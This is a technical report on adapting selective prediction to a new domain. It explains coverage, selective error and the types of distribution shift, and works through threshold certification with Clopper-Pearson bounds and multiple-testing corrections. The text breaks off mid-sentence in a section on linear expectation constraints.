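# Adapting selective prediction to a new domain with unlabeled data or a small labeling budget

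## Answering, abstaining and moving to a new domain

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. A classifier of medical scans can pass a doubtful case to a doctor, and a question-answering system can show no answer instead of a bad one. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the idea to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, under the name "classification with a reject option". The central trade-off is that a model usually makes more errors as it answers more inputs.

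Developers tune such a system on labeled examples from one setting and often run it in another, where people ask about other things or phrase their questions differently. It may then make more errors than its developers meant to allow, or abstain on questions it could have answered. A developer with plenty of labels from the new setting can retune the system. Adapting it is harder when the developer has only unlabeled inputs from the new setting, or a budget for only a few labels.

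### Coverage and selective error

A selective predictor consists of a model f, a confidence score g and a threshold τ. It outputs the answer f(x) if g(x) is at least τ, and otherwise abstains. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) uses this notation and has a person handle the inputs on which the system abstains. For a neural network, the usual score is the highest probability in the output of its softmax, the final layer, which converts raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one.

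Coverage is the share of inputs that the predictor answers. Selective error is the error rate among the answered inputs (many papers say "selective risk"). In symbols:

- coverage = P(g(x) ≥ τ)
- selective error = P(f(x) ≠ y, given that g(x) ≥ τ), where y is the true label

A 10% limit on selective error requires at least 90% accuracy on the answered inputs. Neither number is very informative without the share of inputs answered, since a predictor that abstains on everything makes no errors.

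Lowering τ step by step and plotting selective error against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured points on this curve for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 93.5% of validation images correctly when it had to answer every time. With a threshold set for an error limit of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

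The curve depends on g as well as f. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, at 60% coverage. The error was about 10% when they used the highest softmax probability, and more than 20% when they used a score based on how much the output varied as they switched off random units of the network.

The curve depends on how g ranks the inputs. If all scores are positive, squaring them doesn't change their order or the curve, although τ has to be squared too. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, use this to distinguish selective prediction from calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A badly calibrated score can still rank inputs well. But a fixed τ depends on the scale of g, so it can be wrong for a new domain even if the ranking is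 still good.

### Summarizing the curve

Two summaries of the curve are common. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve (AUACC) averages accuracy over all levels of coverage:

AUACC = ∫ accuracy d(coverage), from coverage 0 to coverage 1

Chen and colleagues estimate the area under the accuracy-coverage curve with the trapezoidal rule, which joins the measured points with straight lines. Other papers report the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. When risk is the error rate, the two areas add up to one.

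The second summary, coverage at a fixed error, is the largest coverage at which selective error stays within a stated limit. This is closer to what a deployer wants to know. Kamath and colleagues trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and another dataset. With the highest softmax probability as the score, coverage was 48.2% at 80% accuracy and 21.1% at 90%, averaged over their choices of the other dataset. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) instead fixes coverage at 80% and 90% and reports the error at each.

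Some benchmarks compute coverage at a fixed error using an oracle threshold, which is chosen with the test labels and is therefore unavailable in deployment. Kamath and colleagues report the maximum possible coverage at the stated accuracy, and *ASPEST* similarly defines the metric by maximizing coverage over all values of τ. These results measure the quality of the score. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, instead reports coverage at a threshold that an algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv picks beforehand, and then checks the error on held-out data. The two kinds of results should not be compared directly.

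Once some target examples have been labeled, Chen and colleagues exclude them from both accuracy and coverage, so a method gets no credit for answering questions whose labels it has already received.

### Three ways in which a domain can differ

The source domain is the distribution on which developers trained and tuned the model with labels. The target domain is the new distribution on which the model must work. A domain here covers inputs and labels together, as in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), where a domain may be one hospital, one camera trap or one user. Some *WILDS* tests use hospitals that are absent from the training data. Others only change the proportions of groups already in the training data, which is a milder problem because every group then has source labels, though some groups may have few.

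Write p for source probabilities and q for target ones.

**Covariate shift** changes how often each input occurs, from p(x) to q(x), but leaves the probability of each label given the full input, p(y|x), unchanged. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, came close to a pure case. They had crowdworkers write SQuAD-style questions about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, using nearly the same instructions and interface as the original dataset. Across more than 100 models, F1 (a score for word overlap with the reference answer) fell by an average of 3.8 points on the Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers answered a sample of the questions themselves and lost at most 3.0 points. So the passages still determined the answers about as well as before, but the models were worse at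 finding them in unfamiliar text.

**Label shift** changes the frequency of the labels, from p(y) to q(y), but not the distribution of inputs with a given label, p(x|y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard example of an epidemic. Pneumonia becomes more common but its symptoms do not change, so a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia than before. For a hypothetical example in question answering, suppose that half of the yes/no questions in the source domain have the answer "yes", and that a certain wording occurs in 60% of the "yes" questions and 20% of the "no" questions. A question with that wording then has the answer "yes" with probability 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. If only a fifth of the target questions have the answer "yes", the probability falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.16), or 43%. A model that relies on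 the wording will still answer "yes" as confidently as before, although "no" is now more likely to be correct.

**A change in the labeling rule** (often called "concept shift") alters p(y|x), so the same input has a different correct answer. Zhang and Choi (2021) collected such questions in *SituatedQA*. For example, the player with the most three-point shots in the NBA was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. They estimate that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, have answers that depend on when or where someone asks. Even with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, the systems were still about 15 points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed than on those whose answers had stayed the same. For a model with fixed weights and no new documents, f(x) and g(x) stay the same on such a question because x is the same, even though the correctness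 of the answer has changed.

Terminology varies between papers. *To Adapt or to Annotate* (Dua, Strubell and colleagues, 2022) and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) use "label shift" for a change in p(y|x). In this report it always means a change in p(y) with p(x|y) fixed. The kind of shift also depends on what counts as the input. If the basketball question includes the date, its two versions are different inputs, each with a stable answer, so the change in labeling rule becomes a covariate shift.

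Real target domains seldom fit one type of shift cleanly. Dua and colleagues tried to sort six question-answering datasets by type of shift, comparing a Wikipedia-trained system's scores on 100 labeled examples from each. They found no appreciable shift in one dataset, a shift only in the inputs in another, a shift only in how answers depend on inputs in two, and both kinds of shift in the remaining two. They reported that the type was quite hard to determine, even with the labels.

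### A thousand questions in two worlds

In an invented example, a question-answering system has a score that is high, medium or low. Its developers have 1,000 labeled source questions and want 90% accuracy on the questions it answers. They also have 1,000 questions from the target domain, and fewer of these score high. World A and World B are two possibilities for how often the system is right on the target questions.

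| Band | Source questions | Source accuracy | Target questions | Accuracy in World A | Accuracy in World B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 96% | 300 | 96% | 85% |
| Medium | 300 | 80% | 400 | 80% | 70% |
| Low | 200 | 50% | 300 | 50% | 40% |

On the source domain, the developers set τ so that the system answers questions in the high and medium bands. It gets 480 + 240 = 720 of 800 questions right, which is 90% accuracy at 80% coverage. Answering any questions in the low band would break the limit.

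On the target domain, the system answers 700 questions at the same threshold. In World A, the accuracy within each band is unchanged and only the mix of questions across bands differs. The system gets 288 + 320 = 608 right, or 86.9%. In World B, it gets 255 + 280 = 535 right, or 76.4%, which leaves 165 wrong answers when the limit is 70.

World A is repairable. The high band has 12 errors in 300 answers, and a 10% limit allows 30, which leaves room for 18 more. Each medium question adds an expected 0.2 errors but raises the allowance by 0.1, so it uses up 0.1 of that room. The system can therefore also answer 180 medium questions, picked at random. It then gives 480 answers, of which 432 are right on average, for 90% accuracy at 48% coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener's definition of a selective classifier permits answering a random part of a band, and Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal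 strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best rule under an error limit has this form. The rule accepts every input whose expected error is below a cut-off, rejects every input above it, and accepts those exactly at the cut-off with a fixed probability. If the score has many distinct values, few inputs fall exactly at the cut-off, so the randomness hardly matters.

The price is steep all the same. Moving accuracy from 86.9% back to 90% costs 22 points of coverage, from 70% to 48%.

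In World B no band reaches 90%, and no mixture of the bands can either. Coverage at a 10% error limit is zero.

| | Source | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage with the old threshold | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy with the old threshold | 90% | 86.9% | 76.4% |
| Largest coverage at 90% accuracy | 80% | 48% | 0% |
| AUACC | 94.1% | 90.4% | 81.3% |

The last row is calculated with accuracy set to 100% at zero coverage, a convention from *ASPEST*, and with straight lines joining the three measured points. World B has an AUACC of 81.3% even though the system is useless at the required accuracy, which is a good reason to distrust AUACC as a guide to deployment. With so few points, the straight lines also overstate the system's performance. In World A, the line crosses 90% accuracy at about 56% coverage, but the real limit is 48%.

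Covariate shift can produce World B as well as World A, because it is a change in the distribution of full inputs, and each band groups many different inputs. Suppose the 300 medium source questions are half short factual ones, which the system gets right 90% of the time, and half multi-step ones, which it gets right 70% of the time, for the overall 80% in the table. If all 400 medium questions in the target domain are multi-step, accuracy in the band falls to 70%, as in World B, even though the system's accuracy on each type of question is unchanged. Weighting source examples by the density ratio (how much more frequent an input is in the target domain than in the source) can correct for this only if the weights distinguish the two types of question within the band.

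### What a developer can change, and with what

Changing τ is the easiest fix. It moves the system to another point on the same curve. This is enough in World A, with some randomness at the cut-off, but in World B it can only make the system abstain.

Changing g changes the curve but not the answers. World B leaves room to improve the curve this way because the system still answers 655 of the 1,000 target questions correctly. A score that ranked all of those above all of the errors would allow 727 answers at 90% accuracy. No real score ranks perfectly, but the difference between 0 and 727 answers is due entirely to the ranking.

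Changing f changes the answers, and usually g as well, since g is most often computed from the output of f. Chen and colleagues sort existing practice by which of the two it updates. Ordinary selective prediction updates neither. Active learning, in which an algorithm chooses examples for people to label, updates f, which then answers every input. Chen and colleagues' own setting, active selective prediction, updates both.

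The data available for adaptation varies. Most developers still have labeled source examples, ideally including some that the model did not train on. Many can collect unlabeled target inputs, either as one batch before the system has to answer or as a stream during use. Some have a labeling budget, which lets them buy true labels for a set number of target examples. Kamath and colleagues assumed no access to the target domain and instead used 2,000 labeled questions from a third domain.

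Target labels are the only one of these materials that let us measure errors in the target domain directly. World A and World B both have 300, 400 and 300 questions in their score bands, so we can't tell them apart by counting scores. Labeling 100 random questions from the high band would reveal about 4 errors in World A and about 15 in World B.

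## Three different failures: threshold, ranking and model

A selective predictor that does badly in a new domain may have a misplaced threshold τ, a score g that ranks answers poorly, or a model f that is mostly wrong. If the threshold is misplaced, another value of τ would meet the error limit at a useful coverage, so moving τ is enough. If the ranking is poor, the model gets many inputs right, but its wrong answers score about as high as its right ones. No value of τ separates the two, so the developer has to change g. If the model is mostly wrong, there are few right answers to select, and the developer has to change f.

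These failures often occur together, and a drop in coverage alone does not show which one caused it. A short calculation separates the model's contribution from those of the threshold and the ranking.

### The most that a perfect ranking can recover

Let a be the model's accuracy when it answers every input, r the required accuracy on the answered inputs, and c the coverage. To meet the requirement, the system has to answer at least a share rc of all inputs correctly. It can't answer more than a share a correctly, because abstaining never turns a wrong answer into a right one. So rc ≤ a, which gives the ceiling:

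c ≤ a / r

A perfect ranking reaches this ceiling because it puts every right answer above every wrong one. The system gives all its right answers first, then adds wrong ones until it reaches the error limit. If a is at least r, the system can answer everything and the ceiling is 100%.

A digit classifier trained on handwriting might get only 24.68% of photographs of house numbers right. If the answers it gives must be 90% accurate, it can answer at most 0.2468/0.90, or 27.42%, of the photographs. Out of 10,000 photographs, it could give 2,468 right answers and 274 wrong ones. People would have to handle the other 7,258, however good the confidence score was. Lowering the required accuracy to 80% would raise the maximum share answered only to 30.85%.

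The area under the accuracy-coverage curve has a similar limit. If a classifier with accuracy a ranks its answers perfectly, its accuracy is 100% up to coverage a and a/c at any higher coverage c. The area is then a + a ln(1/a), or 59.2% for this classifier. Chen and colleagues reached 88.84% on a benchmark of this kind with 100 target labels, which is more than reordering such a classifier's answers could achieve.

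In World A of the earlier example, the system gets 758 of the 1,000 target questions right, so its coverage ceiling at 90% accuracy is 84%. The best threshold reaches 48% coverage. Of the lost coverage, 16 points are therefore due to the model and 36 to the ranking. In World B, the ceiling is 73% and the best threshold gives 0% coverage, so 27 points are due to the model and 73 to the ranking. A developer can hope to recover only part of the coverage lost to the ranking, and can recover none of the coverage lost to the model without changing f.

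### A threshold in the wrong place

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a carefully chosen threshold when the mix of questions changes. They used ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked answers by confidence, using the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. On labeled questions, they picked the most permissive threshold at which a 95% upper confidence bound on selective error stayed within 10%. With a threshold chosen this way, selective error is supposed to exceed 10% in no more than 5% of trials.

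The questions used to pick the threshold were split evenly among easy, medium and hard, while the test questions were 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard. Over 500 random trials with a single threshold, selective error exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Even without the shift, it exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials. Most of the breaches were probably small, since Qwen's selective error on the harder mix averaged 9.9%.

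This test is circular because Salem and colleagues graded a question as hard if the model was unsure of its answer, so a shift toward hard questions was by definition a shift toward low scores. They therefore repeated the test with a different model grading difficulty. The threshold still broke the limit in 31% of trials for Qwen, 36% for Llama and 39% for Gemma.

A stricter threshold would have prevented most of this. Salem and colleagues' method sets separate thresholds for nested groups of questions and falls back on a broader group when a narrow one has too little data. They compared it with a single threshold set to answer the same share of test questions (35% for Qwen and 30% for Llama on the harder mix). The two did equally well, with errors exceeding the limit in only about 1% of trials even in the difficulty group where errors were most frequent. A good single value of τ therefore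 existed, but the researchers had to match the other method's coverage on the test questions to find it. A developer with only the original labels would not have known where to set it.

A threshold can also be too strict. When Salem and colleagues set it using only hard questions, the models answered almost no easy ones. With a threshold set on easy questions, they answered all the easy ones with 0.8% error. Conversely, a threshold set on easy questions gave Qwen 23.3% error on questions that another model found hard.

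A threshold can stop working well when the prompt changes, even if the questions stay the same. With its original prompt, Qwen answered 86.9% of the questions with 7.3% error. A more formal wording made little difference, but a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised selective error to 20.3% and lowered coverage to 67.4%. Salem and colleagues then used labeled answers to the reasoning prompt to choose a new threshold, which reduced the error to 6.7% but also cut coverage to 36.0%.

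They think the failure occurred because the reasoning prompt spread the model's probability more thinly over the options. That would explain the lower coverage but not the higher error, because lower confidence on its own only makes a fixed threshold stricter. Wrong answers that passed the old threshold rose from about 6% of all questions to 14%, so the new prompt must also have produced more confident mistakes.

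Moving τ repaired the error rate here but left coverage at 36%, far below the original 86.9%. The model's accuracy can't explain all of this loss. At the old threshold, the system answered about 54% of all questions correctly under the reasoning prompt, so a perfect ranking would have allowed at least 60% coverage at 90% accuracy. Some of the gap between 36% and 60% arose because the new threshold was stricter than necessary, giving 6.7% error when the limit was 10%, and the rest came from poor ranking.

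A threshold can also be misplaced by misjudging how likely an answer with a given score is to be correct in the new domain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, had 12 versions of small open language models answer factual questions and then judge, in a fresh chat, whether each answer was correct. Moon used the probability of a "correct" verdict as the score, fitted a map from this score to the chance that the answer was correct using labeled questions, and let the system answer when the mapped value exceeded a set level. The map never reverses the order of two scores, so an error in it has the same effect as a misplaced τ.

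The result depended on the direction of transfer. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, while PopQA's questions range from famous to obscure subjects. With a map fitted on TriviaQA and a required chance of 75%, the system answered 29% of PopQA questions. Under a scoring rule where answering improves the score only if accuracy is above 75%, it did worse than if it had abstained on every question. The map fitted on PopQA was too cautious for TriviaQA but still useful. At a required chance of 50%, it clearly beat a prompt that told the model to reply with either an answer or "I abstain", and at 75% there was no clear difference. Moon labels the comparison post hoc, so the sizes of these effects are tentative. This asymmetry would be expected if a given score corresponds to a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA. Without target labels, a developer does not know whether a transferred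 map will be too cautious or not cautious enough.

### A score that ranks badly

Kamath and colleagues showed in 2020 that a better score can raise coverage without labels from the target domain. The SQuAD experiment described earlier used BERT-base, a small model by present standards, and each test mixture was half SQuAD and half one of five other datasets. When the highest softmax probability was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 45% of the time on the others. A single threshold on this probability therefore accepts too many of the unfamiliar questions. The problem comes from mixing the datasets. On test sets drawn entirely from SQuAD or entirely from another dataset, the softmax probability worked about as well as the researchers' replacement for it.

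The replacement was a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the main model is right. Kamath and colleagues used a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer, and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the main model had not seen and 1,600 questions from a third dataset, and used another 800 to tune its settings. Averaged over all 20 pairings of a third dataset with a target dataset, coverage rose from 48% to 56% at 80% accuracy, and from 21% to 29% at 90% accuracy.

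Removing passage length from the calibrator's inputs lowered coverage at 80% accuracy to 52%, probably because length differs between datasets and so helps the calibrator tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Even without the third dataset, a calibrator trained only on SQuAD questions reached 54%, which is more than two-thirds of the gain.

These results also provide a check on the ceiling. The model was 80.95% accurate on SQuAD and averaged 38.9% on the other datasets, so its accuracy on the mixture was 59.9%. Dividing this by the target accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9 gives coverage ceilings of 74.9% and 66.6%, which match the best possible coverage that Kamath and colleagues computed from the test labels. The calibrator closed 29% of the gap between the softmax score and the ceiling at 80% accuracy, and 18% at 90%.

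Kamath and colleagues also tried changing f, the main model. When they added 2,000 questions from the third dataset to its training data, coverage with the softmax score reached 52%, so those questions were more useful as training data for g. But with labels from the target dataset, retraining the main model gave a better risk-coverage curve than training a calibrator.

More recent work asks what the best possible score would be. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs that the model gets right and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. Among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, the one that accepts the fewest wrong answers is a threshold on the likelihood ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x). By Bayes' rule:

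P(right | x) / P(wrong | x) = [a / (1 − a)] × [p_c(x) / p_w(x)]

Since a is the same for every input, ranking by the likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking by the probability of being right. This is the best ranking available from x, but it is perfect only if x determines whether the answer is right.

To estimate the ratio, Heng and Soh sort labeled source examples into those the model got right and those it got wrong. One of their scores compares a new input's distances to its nearest neighbors in the two groups, measured in the network's internal representation. They then add the gap between the network's two largest raw outputs, a score Liang and colleagues had proposed. The lemma guarantees the best ranking only for the true densities in the target domain. The estimates come from the source domain, so they can rank inputs poorly if the model makes its mistakes on different kinds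 of input in the target domain.

Heng and Soh tested the combined score with the image model CLIP on ImageNet and six altered versions of it, including sketches and corrupted images. The area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 8.4% with the highest softmax probability to 5.0% with the combined score. The gap between raw outputs alone reached 5.7%, so adding the likelihood ratio accounted for only 0.7 points of the 3.4-point drop. On a shifted set of Amazon product reviews, the best combination lowered the area only from 13.9% to 13.6%. Their main results do not include coverage at a fixed error rate, so the gain for a deployer with a 10% error limit is unknown.

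They also rescale the area so that, for any given model, a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random ranking scores 1. This removes most of the effect of the model's accuracy. The rescaled area fell from 0.39 to 0.16 on the image sets, but only from 0.40 to 0.39 on the reviews.

*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) improves the confidence score by requiring more information from the answering model. The model answers questions about images and has to crop the part of the image that it relied on. A smaller model then rates whether the answer is correct, whether the crop shows the right region, and whether the answer fits the crop. The confidence score is a weighted sum of these three ratings. Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the smaller model on one open model's answers to questions from two datasets. They then applied it unchanged to five other benchmarks and to answers from OpenAI's o3 and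 Google's Gemini-3-Pro.

The table compares some of their results, and those of Kamath and colleagues, with the ceiling a/r. For the SQuAD mixtures, the ordinary score is the softmax probability. For the image questions, it comes from a model of the same size that received the same crops but was trained only to predict whether the answer was correct. V\* Bench has questions about small details in large images, VizWiz has photographs and questions from blind people, and AdVQA has questions that people wrote to make models answer incorrectly.

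| Answering model and test | Required accuracy | Coverage, ordinary score | Coverage, improved score | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SQuAD mixtures | 80% | 48.2% | 56.1% | 74.9% |
| BERT, SQuAD mixtures | 90% | 21.1% | 29.4% | 66.6% |
| o3, V\* Bench | 95% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 90.4% |
| o3, VizWiz | 80% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 58.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, V\* Bench | 95% | 40.7% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, AdVQA | 90% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 90.4% |

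The gains are uneven, and the largest, for Gemini-3-Pro on V\* Bench, is less impressive than it looks because simply prompting an existing model to judge the answers gave 93.5% coverage. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's main table features, for each benchmark, the strictest error limit at which some method reached double-digit coverage. Coverage is low at strict limits, so a better score can multiply it most easily there. Averaged over seven error limits from 1% to 30%, coverage for o3 on V\* Bench rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. Ranking is still the larger problem in most of these rows. On VizWiz, o3 gets 46.9% of the questions right, which would allow 58.6% coverage with perfect ranking, and the better score achieves a fifth of that.

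### What an oracle threshold leaves out

All the coverages in the table use an oracle threshold, which gives every score its best τ. This is a sensible way to compare scores, because they have different scales and any practical rule for choosing τ would add its own mistakes. A rule that happened to suit one score could make it look better than another with the same ranking.

Coverage at a fixed error also cannot reveal a misplaced threshold, because an oracle sets τ using the test labels. Suppose every score in the target domain rose by 0.1 while the answers stayed the same. The oracle would raise τ by 0.1 as well, so coverage at a fixed error would not change. A deployed system would keep its old τ and let through many more wrong answers. Coverage at a fixed error therefore measures f and g together. It is the highest coverage a developer could get at that error by moving τ, but it does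 not show whether the developer could have found that τ without the test labels.

On a small test set, even this maximum is uncertain, and it tends to be too high because the search over τ favors thresholds where the accepted answers contain few errors by chance. V\* Bench has only 191 questions. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach had o3 answer them five times and scored each run separately, coverage at 5% error averaged 22.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points.

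They also ran a test without the oracle, choosing thresholds on held-out questions from one of their training sources and applying them unchanged to o3's answers on the five benchmarks. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and an abstention earned zero. Their score averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary one, so it was still better with a threshold that a developer could have set in practice. But under this rule, answering gains points on average whenever accuracy is above two-thirds, so a system could earn points with an error rate far above the 5% to 20% limits in the table.

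## Certifying a threshold with a few random target labels

A developer with a small labeling budget can choose τ without an oracle. They label a random sample of target inputs and look for a certified threshold, meaning one at which the system makes so few errors on the sample that a selective error above the limit would be implausible. The method doesn't change f or g, so it can only correct a badly placed threshold. But because all the evidence comes from the target domain, it assumes nothing about how the two domains are related or how good the model is. It requires only that the sample be random and that later inputs come from the same distribution. This makes it a natural baseline for more elaborate methods, which are worth using only if they recover more coverage with the same labels.

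### How many labels a certificate needs

Suppose the developer fixes τ before seeing any labels. The system answers n of the sampled inputs and gets k of them wrong. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound U is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have probability δ:

P(Binomial(n, U) ≤ k) = δ

The developer accepts the threshold if U is at most the error limit α. With δ = 5%, a threshold whose true selective error is above α passes in at most 5% of samples. This holds for any sample size because the bound uses the exact binomial distribution.

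If the system makes no errors on the sample, the left side is (1 − U)ⁿ. Requiring U ≤ α then gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 10% limit, 0.9²⁸ is 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%, so the developer needs 29 answered inputs without an error. A 5% limit takes 59 and a 1% limit takes 299. Every error on the sample raises the number:

| Errors on the sample | Answers needed, 10% limit | Answers needed, 5% limit | Answers needed, 1% limit |
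|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

These are counts of answered inputs. In a random sample, the system abstains on some of the inputs that the developer has paid to label, so the number of labels to buy is roughly the number in the table divided by coverage. At 48% coverage, 29 answers take about 60 labels. At 10% coverage they take 290, and a 1% limit takes about 2,990. (A developer who has already fixed τ can avoid this waste by sampling only from inputs that score above it.)

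The test rarely certifies an unsafe threshold, but a safe one often fails by chance when the sample is small. In World A of the earlier example, if τ admits only the high band, the system answers 30% of target questions and gets 4% of those wrong. A sample of 100 labels contains about 30 such questions, and the threshold passes only if all 30 answers are right, which happens 29% of the time. With about 340 labels, the system answers about 103 questions and the threshold passes with up to five errors, so the chance of passing rises to 77%.

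Mistakes in the labels have a similar effect. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the right/wrong judgments used to set Qwen's threshold on ARC Challenge, coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%. Flipping 10% reduced it to 8.5%. If annotators mark 5% of right answers as wrong, 29 right answers in a row look error-free only 23% of the time. Random mistakes mostly reduce coverage. An annotator who tends to agree with the model's wrong answers would be more dangerous, because some of those answers would be labeled as right.

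### Three kinds of guarantee

The Clopper-Pearson test gives a high-probability guarantee. In at least 95% of random draws of the calibration sample (the labeled examples used to choose τ), the chosen threshold has a selective error within the limit. A developer usually deploys one threshold from one sample, so this is normally the guarantee they want.

A weaker guarantee holds only on average. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, define it as

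E[accepted errors] / E[accepted answers] ≤ α

where both averages run over calibration samples as well as new inputs. Suppose that half of all calibration samples lead to a threshold with 5% selective error and the other half to one with 15%, at the same coverage. The average guarantee holds at a 10% limit, but half of all developers would deploy a threshold that breaks it.

A method's name does not reliably indicate its guarantee. Salem and colleagues call their Clopper-Pearson rule "conformal risk control", while *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) uses that name for a method that controls an average.

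The third guarantee concerns a whole batch of inputs that the system scores together. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, limit the expected share of errors among the accepted answers in the batch, counting an empty selection as zero. Their method starts with a labeled sample of n inputs, on which the model gets n₀ wrong. Each new answer receives a p-value, which is roughly the share of those wrong answers that were more confident than it. A small p-value means that few known mistakes looked as convincing. The method then sorts the m answers in the batch by p-value and accepts the first j, for the largest j that satisfies

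p₍ⱼ₎ × m × (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ αj

Here p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest p-value. The fraction estimates the model's error rate, so the left side estimates the number of wrong answers accepted, and the right side is the number allowed. Huang and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors among accepted answers is then at most α if the labeled sample and the batch come from the same distribution. On hard mathematics problems with a 5% limit, the share was 4.72%, compared with 11.32% for another method.

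The batch guarantee differs from the average one because it weights every batch equally, however many answers the batch contains. Suppose the system answers 900 questions in each of half the batches, with 81 errors (9%), and 100 in each of the others, with 19 errors (19%). The pooled error is 10%, but the average error rate across batches is 14%. Neither guarantee limits the error in any particular batch.

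### Searching for the best threshold

So far, τ was fixed before the developer saw the labels. In practice, developers try many thresholds because they want the most permissive one that passes. Each unsafe threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of them passes can be much higher. When one does, the developer will tend to choose it over a safe threshold because it is more permissive.

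The table shows four candidate thresholds for an invented sample of 100 labels. The last column gives the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer if the selective error were exactly 10%. The Clopper-Pearson bound is at most 10% whenever this probability is 5% or less.

| Inputs answered | Errors | Probability if the true error were 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 4.2% |
| 40 | 1 | 8.0% |
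| 50 | 1 | 3.4% |
| 60 | 2 | 5.3% |

If a developer picks the most permissive threshold that passes, the model answers 50 of the 100 inputs, but the 95% confidence no longer applies. A Bonferroni correction restores that confidence by dividing δ by the number of candidate thresholds. With four candidates, the probability must be at most 1.25%, and none of them passes.

Fixed-sequence testing restores the confidence in another way. The developer orders the candidates from strict to permissive before seeing the labels, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. In the example, the strictest threshold passes and the next one fails, so the system answers 30 inputs. The developer can only end up with an unsafe threshold if the first unsafe one in the order passes. Because the order doesn't depend on the labels, the probability of that is at most 5%. However, an early failure ends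 the search even if later candidates would have passed, so the first candidate has to be permissive enough for the system to answer at least 29 of the labeled inputs.

A Bonferroni correction costs less in larger samples, since the minimum number of error-free answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates L:

n ≥ ln(L/δ) / −ln(1 − α)

At a 10% limit, the minimum number of labels rises from 29 for one candidate threshold to 57 for 20 and 73 for 100. Wang and colleagues give essentially the same formula for the minimum number their certificate requires.

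Salem and colleagues searched 100 thresholds without a correction, which helps explain why 9% to 11% of their trials broke the limit even without a shift. They attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid at any sample size, and a smaller sample makes the test stricter. Some of the excess is probably measurement noise, because they counted a breach whenever the error on the test half exceeded 10%, which can happen by chance when the true error is slightly lower. When they halved δ to 2.5%, Qwen's breaches fell from 11.0% to 5.4% of trials, while coverage fell only from 84.9% to 83.0%.

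Searching also weakens average guarantees. Aldirawi and colleagues analyze an extreme case where each of m settings looks good or bad independently of the others. Suppose a developer has 50 labels and 100 settings, each with a true error of 20%, and the limit is 10%. Each setting has a 1.9% chance of passing their average-error test, but the chance that at least one passes is 85%, so the expected error is 17%. The effect is usually much smaller for thresholds on a single score, because they overlap heavily. For the general case with n labels, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the average loss can exceed the limit by an amount of order √(log m / n), and that no better rate is possible with this selection method. With 100 candidates and 1,000 labels, their bound on the excess is 5.6 percentage points.

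That loss is an average over all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. Wang and colleagues point out that the corresponding excess in selective error is larger, because the excess loss is divided by coverage. At 50% coverage, an excess loss of 5.6 points becomes an excess selective error of about 11 points.

### Linear expectation constraints

Wang and several of the same colleagues had earlier proposed a much cheaper rule, called linear expectation constraints. Each accepted right answer counts as −α and each accepted wrong answer as 1 − α. The selective error is within the limit exactly when the expected value of this count is zero or less. The rule tries every score in the calibration sample as a threshold and takes the most permissive one for which

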